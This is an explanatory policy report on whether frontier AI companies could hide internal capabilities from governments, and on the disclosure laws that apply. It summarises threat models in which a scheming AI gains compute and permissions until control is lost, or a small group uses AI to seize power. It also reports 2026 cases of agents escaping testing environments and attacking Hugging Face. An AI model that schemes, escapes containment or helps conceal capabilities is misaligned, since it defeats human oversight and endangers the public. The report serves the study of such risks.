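# Whether an AI company could hide frontier capabilities from its own government

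## What it would mean to hide a frontier capability from a government

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI systems. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all based in California. Their staff often work with new systems for weeks or months before customers get them, and during that time the company knows something about the state of the technology that outsiders may not. Those outsiders include the host government, which has legal authority over the company's headquarters and main operations. For most leading developers, that is the US government. Whether such a company could hide its best systems from its own government, and for how long, depends on the law, physical traces such as power use, the loyalty of employees, and what officials do with the hints they get.

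Hiding a frontier capability would mean concealing an ability at or beyond the best that any released system has shown. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, had such a capability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it was the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Anthropic already had this capability internally before April.

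### Internal deployment and the internal lead

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development by whether the system already performs tasks and produces value. In practice the line is hard to draw, because the people who test a model are often the people who want to use it, and an in-house system can change from week to week with no release date to mark a fixed version.

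The in-house version of a model can also do things that the public version cannot. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. An in-house system may have permission to read the company's code or start training runs. So a company can have a capability that no one outside it has, even when anyone can buy access to the same underlying model.

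A company's internal lead is the difference between its best internal system and the best one it has released. The lead can be expressed in months or as a difference in ability, such as a higher test score or a task that only the internal system can do. A company can have an internal lead without having a frontier capability. If it trails its rivals, it may be testing a model that only matches what a competitor already sells, and a government would lose little by not knowing about that model.

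### Why a company would use a system without selling it

Research is probably the strongest reason to keep a system internal. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers supply the scarcest and most valuable labour in these companies, so a system that does part of their work helps the leading company extend its lead. Selling that system would give competitors the same help. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) makes this argument with a modest early example, a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and kept for its own engineers. Stix and colleagues expect that some of the most capable systems will only ever be used inside the company.

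Safety and cost can both give a company reason to delay releasing a model. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of an Anthropic announcement, which described Mythos as the most powerful model the company had developed and placed it in a new tier that was larger and more expensive than the previous one. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was "being deliberate" about the release because of the model's strength. An expensive model may also be worth running for a few hundred researchers well before it makes sense as a product. Anthropic also told Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

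Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is holding a model back for safety tests or to outrun its rivals, because in either case they see only that the company has released nothing.

The research motive grows with the share of research that AI can do. OpenAI published new figures on this on 18 November 2026, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes. In October, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they hand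 to agents, so the rise may reflect better delegation as well as better models. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), though running time is weak evidence of quality.

People still set the direction of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, while staff set priorities and judge which results to pursue. By Anthropic's own index, its model Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but The Rundown AI notes that the index relies partly on Claude's ratings. METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined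 tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI, is therefore partial, but it is already useful enough to make an unreleased model worth having.

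### How long models have stayed inside

According to AI Frontiers, companies usually release a model months after they have it working. Few cases can be dated, because companies seldom publish when their staff began using a model, and most of the available dates give only a minimum for the interval.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 while holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level in the leading international mathematics competition. At the end of that month, AI Frontiers reported that the second model's release was still months away. The documented delay for Mythos is shorter. Fortune's story of 26 March 2026 shows that training had finished by then, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the document that accompanies a release, is dated 7 April. Anthropic therefore had the trained model for at least twelve days before release, and longer if training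 finished before the leak.

Model 2 is the clearest case of a model in heavy use that nobody outside the company could buy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described it on 14 August 2026. SiliconANGLE reported that it was more capable than Mythos 5, though the improvement was smaller than the one Mythos Preview had brought, and that staff used it to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. The report assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so a month passed before the public heard of Model 2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its next and more capable public models, dates their release to 1 September, seven weeks after 15 July. At 1.9 times the old pace, seven weeks of progress equals about three months of progress in earlier years.

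OpenAI's Astra shows a different kind of gap, between learning what a model can do and telling the public. OpenAI was running training experiments on Astra-class models by July 2026. On 7 August it had preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a category in its own safety framework, and it moved the model into more secure research environments. It published this on 6 September. By 26 October, Willison (2026), a software developer who reviews new models, listed GPT-6 Astra among OpenAI's publicly available models. Training experiments are not yet internal deployment, so these dates give only a rough idea of the gap's length.

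Each of these intervals ends when the public found out, but officials may have known sooner. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, already evaluates some models before release by agreement with the companies. A seven-week gap before release is therefore an opportunity for concealment, but it does not show that the government knew nothing during that time.

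### What there is to hide, and ways of hiding it

Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably establish on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how companies use them. These are three separate things a company could hide, and a fourth is what a system has discovered.

A government that knows a system exists may still misjudge its ability. METR had access to non-public data about Anthropic's July models, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two parties that had both studied the models at length could still disagree about whether they had reached that threshold.

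A company could also hide how it uses a model. Officials might know about a model and its test scores but not know that the company is using it to design its successor or to plan business strategy from private data. The company could hide such uses even if the model had already been released.

A company can share an AI system's discoveries without sharing the system. A proof, a software flaw or a better way to train models fits in a document, and may remain valuable for years after the model is obsolete. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. OpenAI chose the date, and until then only it had the results and the model. Developers guard discoveries about training methods most closely. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed much of the evidence, saying it was protecting information "that could accelerate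 other AI developers".

The ways of hiding a capability also differ in how the law treats them and in how many people have to take part. The easiest is for the company to say nothing about a model, which involves no lie. Readers of voluntary reports have little defence against this. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called Anthropic's August disclosures good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

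A misleading report is harder to define, because each sentence in it may be true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of what Anthropic wrote in August about how much its research had sped up. Anthropic had said that concern should begin at a doubling. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. This is a mild case, because Anthropic showed the fuller version to an outside evaluator, thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and admitted in public that it was less confident than before. But someone who read only the public sentence would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the speed-up had not reached two.

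Active deception means making false statements, altering records, or giving government testers a weakened model while staff use the strong one. It requires more accomplices than staying silent, and it leaves evidence of intent.

### Who would have to find out

"The government" is many bodies with different powers and different contacts. CAISI tests models. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, breaks codes and protects government systems. The White House negotiates with company leaders, Congress can summon them, and states have their own laws and prosecutors. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's models acted improperly on websites, including some belonging to federal, state and local agencies. The company briefed the White House and separately notified each agency involved.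 What one office hears may not reach the others, so one part of the government can know about a capability that remains hidden from the rest.

Even within one office, officials who receive a signal still have to understand it and then act on it. METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard understanding can be. Its team spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI was accelerating the company's R&D, reviewed internal performance data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very uncertain. An official with a power bill or a rumour would have far less to go on. Action also depends on legal authority, political will, and whether the capability still matters by the time anyone decides.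 One state, California, acted on incidents that had already happened. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents had escaped their testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

A detection channel is any route by which a government could learn of a hidden capability. Companies file reports under disclosure laws and publish others by choice. Suppliers, utilities and investors hold records of a company's chips, electricity, buildings and finances. Unusually fast research, surprising discoveries or patent applications may reveal a hidden system, as may an accident that reaches someone else's computers. Employees may talk to journalists, regulators or friends, and documents may leak by mistake, as the Mythos draft did. Government testers may examine a model before release, officials may learn things from company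 staff with security clearances, and intelligence agencies may have informants or intercepts. Rivals and business partners may pass on what they notice.

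## Theoretical arguments about whether a secret lead could last

A company that wants to profit from a secret only has to keep it until its lead is too large for others to undo. The argument that this is possible is that the best use of a very strong AI system is to do more AI research, which needs no customers. AI systems would do most of the work, so a small group of people could direct it. Progress might then be fast enough to build such a lead in a few months, and most detection channels are slow.

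Stix and colleagues worked through a version of this argument in 2025. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which had been improving about threefold a year, so after a year the same result took a third of the computing. Suppose a company uses an unreleased system to raise the yearly improvement to ninefold. It would then make a year's worth of ordinary progress in six months, because two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. Stix and colleagues describe the system as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed; what triples is the yearly factor. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold improvement each year and would compress a year's progress into four months.

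The company would use each new system to build the next, and progress would keep getting faster. In the extreme case, an intelligence explosion, advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months. Stix and colleagues think better software alone might be enough to cause one. Outsiders have often judged AI progress by chip purchases and data centre construction, but a software explosion would need little more of either, so it "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

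The paper describes two ways this could end badly. In the first, the AI system doing the research is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Because its results are good, the developers give it more computing power and wider permissions, and by the time they notice the problem they may be unable to take back control. In the second, the AI obeys, and the danger comes from an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to it. Their company could outcompete human-run businesses in almost any industry. Governments come to depend on its systems, or the group uses them to seize power. Coups have usually needed many conspirators, any of whom could refuse or talk, but AI systems could replace most of them. These scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they assume there are no effective rules for internal deployment.

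### Whom the company would tell

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will by default hide it for some months while using it for research. In his essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), AGI means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. The company's leaders would hide it because they feared a public backlash, faster competition and a forced halt. Only a few teams, the leadership and security staff would know what the newest systems could do, and a few dozen people would have to judge whether those systems were safe.

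Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears. Stix and colleagues collected two older cases that suggest similar or longer delays, though before release rather than announcement. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and Voice Engine, a speech generator, for more than a year. More recently, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimated in *Under the Radar* that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. That is not long to exploit a secret, but the institute thought the gap was probably widening because companies had begun giving new models to selected partners before the public.

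Kokotajlo does not expect the company to hide AGI from the whole government, because a president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. If the company had already told him and asked for his help in keeping the technology from China, he would see the whistleblower as a traitor and could help discredit them. Probably no other part of the government could stop the project without his approval. So a few people in the executive branch would know about the project, while the public and most of Congress would not, much as in the Manhattan Project.

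This reasoning depends on how likely the company's leaders think a leak is. Telling the president would give them some protection if the project leaked, but he could also take it over or stop it. Leaders who were confident they could keep the secret might decide not to tell him. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, another essay from 2025, lists the fear of nationalisation among the reasons a company might hide its progress. Readers who replied to Kokotajlo on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether telling the president would be desirable. One argued that it would simply move the power into his hands. Another hoped that the winning company would withhold its system from the executive branch for the last week or two.

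Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy because he thought announcements would make rivals race harder. He now thinks rivals will race as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. Someone replied that American companies probably spy on each other less well than states do, so openness could still help a company's domestic competitors a great deal. That gives a company a commercial reason to stay silent even if it has nothing to fear from officials.

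### Customers and money

A company can do AI research without customers only if its systems can learn without them. Kokotajlo concedes that secrecy might fail if training depended on something like continual learning from millions of customer interactions. Anthropic trained Model 2 and used it heavily without selling it, so current methods do not require every new model to have customers.

Money is a harder constraint. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives $10 billion to $100 billion as its central guess for the cost of an intelligence explosion, but its full range, $70 million to $2 trillion, is so wide that the central guess means little. Private companies have financed single projects on that scale, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas development, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But investors in AI care about users and revenue, and a secret product has no users.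 Revenue also pays for computing power, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* By Todd's figures, which exclude Google's Gemini, the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. A company that stopped selling would give up this income while its rivals kept theirs.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that the company would keep earning money by selling weaker models, as companies with an internal lead already do. It could also work with a few clients, such as trading firms, that earn a great deal from each hour of expert labour. It therefore wouldn't need customers for the hidden system, but it would probably still need them for its public models, which would have to stay good enough to compete. Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI co-founder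 Ilya Sutskever, is an exception, because investors have financed it although it has never released a model. The America First Policy Institute notes that the US government has no visibility into the company because it has released nothing.

### How few people the work needs

Stix and colleagues distinguish three groups that might have access to an internal system: the whole company, selected teams, or a handful of leaders. Restricting access to the smaller groups is practical only if AI can do the work of the people left out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. AI already does most of the work. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company adopted. AI also does most of the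 review, since people at Anthropic look at only about 50 of an estimated 50 to 100 million agent transcripts a week. People still make the large decisions, but in one project agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

These figures make it believable that a few people could run a large research programme, but they do not show that so few know about one today. The America First Policy Institute writes of thousands of employees who learn of a new model before the government does. Excluding most of them would slow the company down because people are still the bottleneck. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Excluding employees will slow the company less as agents take over more decisions, and Pistillo and colleagues report that companies expect to complete that transfer in 2027 or 2028.

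AI workers may also keep secrets better than people do. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that AI workers cannot leave the workplace, and that the company can record everything they write and erase their memories. The company could move junior human researchers to other projects to avoid a noticeable wave of departures, and use AI to monitor the computers of those who remain.

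All this assumes that the agents stay where the company puts them. Replacing employees with agents leaves fewer people who might talk, but it adds software that might escape, as some did in 2026. Fortune (2026) linked an unreleased OpenAI model to hacks by escaped agents. Pistillo and colleagues say that the year's first real-world cases of AI systems partly slipping out of human control arose from internal deployment and involved all the leading companies. Stix and colleagues had feared that there would be no warning shots. These cases gave a partial warning, since they revealed misbehaviour but not how fast research was moving.

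### Sudden jumps and close rivals

One commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubted that a few months of hidden research would matter so much. The scenario seemed to need a sudden jump in ability, and the commenter thought steady acceleration was more likely, often with diminishing returns to extra intelligence. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that outsiders could guess what a company three to nine months ahead had achieved, because they already know which problems come next, such as longer tasks and better memory.

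*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* replies that progress that is smooth for insiders can look sudden to everyone else. If companies keep releasing models at the same intervals while research speeds up, each release brings a larger improvement. Claude Mythos Preview looks like an example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the model's overall benchmark score that it could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person 87 hours. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months before it announced Mythos Preview, was about 12 hours. The estimate converts one index into another, so the exact figure is doubtful. But anyone who had extrapolated from public models in March 2026 would probably have underestimated what Anthropic had.

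Nothing yet resembles an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no system can yet design and develop its own successor unaided, and that such a system is not inevitable. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is close to the doubling in Stix and colleagues' example, though the two measure different things. This speed-up did not stay secret. METR published its assessment, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared the same day. But METR had seen the data only because Anthropic gave it access, which a company bent on secrecy would not have done.

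Rivals can end a secret lead even if nobody detects it. If a competitor releases an equally strong system after three months, the hidden system is no longer ahead of the public frontier, and the government has learned what such systems can do. The commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* added that cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, which makes being first less valuable. If only one or two companies were in contention, a lead could last longer, but the government would know whom to watch. Kwon and Casper criticise a proposed federal law under which officials could demand code and model weights but would first have to know which companies to investigate. Officials would have little trouble identifying them if there were only two candidates.

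After weighing most of these objections, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* judges a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". That wording seems about right, but it leaves open how the likelihood changes over time.

### A simple model of detection

Besides leaks, financial records and intercepted communications, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists interviews with researchers and people close to them as a detection channel. Suppose each channel has a constant monthly detection rate, where 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance of detection in any given month. The chance that a channel with rate r₁ finds nothing in T months is exp(−r₁T). If the channels work independently, the chance that none of them finds anything is the product of these terms, which is exp(−rT), where r is the sum of all the rates.

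If four channels each have a rate of 0.05, r is 0.20. If only one of them works, r is 0.05. These rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Months in hiding | Chance of staying hidden, r = 0.20 | Chance of staying hidden, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 86% |
| 6 | 30% | 74% |
| 9 | 17% | 64% |
| 12 | 9% | 55% |

The chance of keeping a lead secret depends only on the detection rate multiplied by time. A company exposed to all four channels for a year has a 9% chance of doing so. It can raise this to 55% by disabling three of the channels or by finishing in three months.

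Real channels are not independent, because one cause can affect several of them. If a company tells only thirty people about a system, it lowers several rates at once, since fewer employees can leak, an intelligence agency has fewer people to recruit or overhear, and fewer people could contradict the company's account to government testers.

If an outsider doesn't know how few people know a secret, using an average rate will understate the chance that it lasts. If half of all companies are tight, with a total rate of 0.05, and half are loose, with a rate of 0.35, the average is still 0.20. But a secret has a 55% chance of lasting a year in a tight company and a 1.5% chance in a loose one, which averages to 28%, about three times the 9% in the table. A company that has kept a secret for a year is about 97% likely to be a tight one and will probably keep it for the next few months as well,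 so hearing nothing for a year should not reassure a government much.

The model also assumes that every detection is convincing. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that the public might dismiss an employee's warning as more AI hype. One of Kokotajlo's readers thought it likely that people in the industry and investors "basically know what is happening", while everyone else can ignore them for lack of credible sources. If officials act only on a second signal, the chance of staying hidden becomes exp(−rT) × (1 + rT). With r = 0.20, that is 66% at six months instead of 30%. A commenter suggested that a whistleblower should bring model outputs or internal correspondence as proof, and the essay's author became somewhat more optimistic that a warning could be credible.

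A short takeoff, a quick passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, makes concealment easier because it reduces T. A company that needs a year's worth of ordinary progress and works at s times the ordinary speed has to hide for 12/s months. With r = 0.20, its chance of staying hidden that long is 9% at ordinary speed, 30% at double speed and 55% at four times. A short takeoff also gives officials less time to respond. METR needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic with the company's cooperation. If a government needed as long, it would have to discover a six-month project within the first three and a half months to finish its assessment before the project ended, and there is a 50% chance that it would discover the project too late.

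But this calculation assumes that the monthly chance of detection is the same however fast the company works. That is reasonable for detection through an employee's growing unease or a quarterly report. However, each striking discovery or escaped agent also gives outsiders a chance to notice something, and a company that works twice as fast may produce twice as many of them in a month. If every detection rate rises in proportion to speed, the monthly rate becomes rs while the time in hiding is still 12/s months, so the chance of staying hidden is exp(−12r) at any speed. A short takeoff therefore protects a secret only to the extent that the danger of exposure comes from people and routine reporting rather than from the research itself.

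## What disclosure laws require for models that are never released

A legal duty to report is the most direct way for a government to learn about a hidden system, because officials do not have to wait for an accident or a disloyal employee to reveal it. Most AI laws, however, apply that duty when a model is released. Congress has not required American companies to tell the federal government about models they use only internally. The main reporting duty now in force in the United States is a California requirement to submit confidential risk summaries every few months.

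### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations), including those used in later fine-tuning. A company can therefore come under the law before it has anything to sell. Most of the duties, however, apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, would probably not have to file regular reports with California even if it had trained one above the threshold.

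The best-known duty is to publish a transparency report for each new model that a company "deploys", which means making it available to a third party. The duty doesn't cover models that stay inside the company or are shared only with outside evaluators.

Large developers must also publish a framework, a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework has to cover risks from models that only employees use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

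The statute does not define "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could mean how long staff use a model, how closely they connect it to other systems or how much they rely on its work. A company that wanted to postpone the review could say that its researchers were still testing the model. Kwon and Casper also discuss using a numerical threshold instead, such as the total computing power spent on running a model. That would be harder for companies to game, though it might be a poor guide to danger. Even a careful framework describes procedures and need not name any models.

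The provision most likely to expose a hidden model requires a confidential filing. Every three months, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The developer may instead follow "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

This filing covers only catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a company had a model that doubled the speed of its research, it could leave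 the model out of the filing unless it had assessed the model for one of these risks.

A careful company would probably assess such a model for loss of control. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August discussed Model 2. An honest summary of a similar assessment would at least reveal to Cal OES that a stronger model existed. But the state receives only the summary, without the test results behind it, and Kwon and Casper point out that the state cannot independently check what the company writes.

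Three months is also long compared with recent internal leads, such as Anthropic's seven weeks or more with Model 2. If a company files every 13 weeks, a seven-week period chosen at random has only a 54% chance of including a filing date. A company working at 1.9 times the ordinary pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, makes nearly six months of ordinary progress between filings.

Even a complete and timely summary might not reach the federal government. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Kwon and Casper say that the state may pass reports on to other agencies, including the federal government, but the statute's list of what the state may share includes incident reports and reports from employees, not the internal-use summaries. The statute does not expressly forbid sharing the summaries, but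 officials would need to find authority to do so elsewhere.

A company could also have a system that federal officials know about but California officials do not. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

Any frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use, so it could reveal an unreleased model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. But few incidents qualify. Theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The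 other two kinds of qualifying incident are actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

This threshold mattered in July 2026, when agents running on experimental, unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), so the law did not require OpenAI to report it. Even a lower threshold would not have required a prompt report,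 because the 15-day reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This makes lying riskier but does not affect a company that says nothing. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish. They must keep the full versions for five years, which would help an investigator who already suspected something.

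A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but they do not appear in the penalty clause.

Lawmakers had considered a stricter law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the changes that the bill's supporters made to answer opponents. Earlier versions required companies to disclose their risk assessments of internal models to the public, a requirement later replaced by the confidential summary. They also provided for independent audits from 2030, set a maximum penalty of $10 million and covered some incidents that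 had caused no harm.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York copied much of California's text. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts how Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments removed an annual independent audit, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the act's protections for whistleblowers. They also brought in California's internal-use summaries. The main differences that remain are these:

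| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the regulator agrees to |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
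| Passing summaries to other agencies | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Registration of large developers | None | Required, with renewal every two years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The power to share summaries could matter more than the shorter deadlines. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new regulator, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, send internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion. From January 2027, a federal agency could lawfully learn of an unreleased model from New York if the company had described it and someone in the office saw why it mattered.

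Registration gives the regulator a list of companies to watch. The section on *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the statement covers the company's names, addresses and major owners. The statement does not cover the company's models, but the regulator may write rules that require additional reports, a power California's law does not grant. The regulator could use that power to ask for a list of internal systems.

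The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A company might try to avoid it by letting only staff in other states use a hidden model, but that would be awkward if many of its researchers worked in New York. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

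### The European Union and China

Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act covers many models that companies use only internally, even though the act mostly regulates general-purpose models when a company places them on the market. The act also applies to an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use". Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the act, says that a company that builds its own model into such a system should count as having placed the model on the market. Staff usually connect a model to code, tools and data, which Kwon and Casper argue makes it part of a system.

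A qualification in the same recital weakens their argument. Under it, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that research on its next model is such a process, and a regulator could answer that the research is essential to the products the company sells. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding on their own, so the question would need a ruling. An exemption for systems built solely for scientific research is less likely to help the company, because Kwon and Casper read it as not covering work on commercial models.

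The act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, or of learning that it will. If this duty covers internal models, it could reveal one before its training is complete. But the act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service, so it is also unclear whether the duty applies to models used only internally.

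The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, covers the time before release more explicitly. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release it. But Kwon and Casper found that the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the company places the model on the market. For an internal model, European officials would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

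The EU is a foreign regulator for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a model that they run and use only in California may have too little connection with Europe for the act to apply. The act matters most for a European developer such as Mistral, whose home government, France, is bound by it.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. A developer such as DeepSeek would not have to do either for a model that only its own researchers used. This gap is weaker evidence of official ignorance than a similar gap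 in the United States would be, because the Chinese state has other ways of getting answers from its companies.

### Federal rules, revoked and proposed

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule that applied whether or not a model was released. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the government about the training, their security measures, who held the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

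In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun to compel these reports. That September the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make them permanent. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on large training runs under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. While the order was in force, a company that hid a large training run would have broken a federal duty, and no comparable duty has replaced it.

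Members of Congress have proposed several replacements. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. Kwon and Casper found a mismatch in its definitions. The duty to cooperate covers any company developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which arguably includes a model used only for research. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as releasing a system outside the developer's custody. The ban would not affect a company that never meant to release its model.

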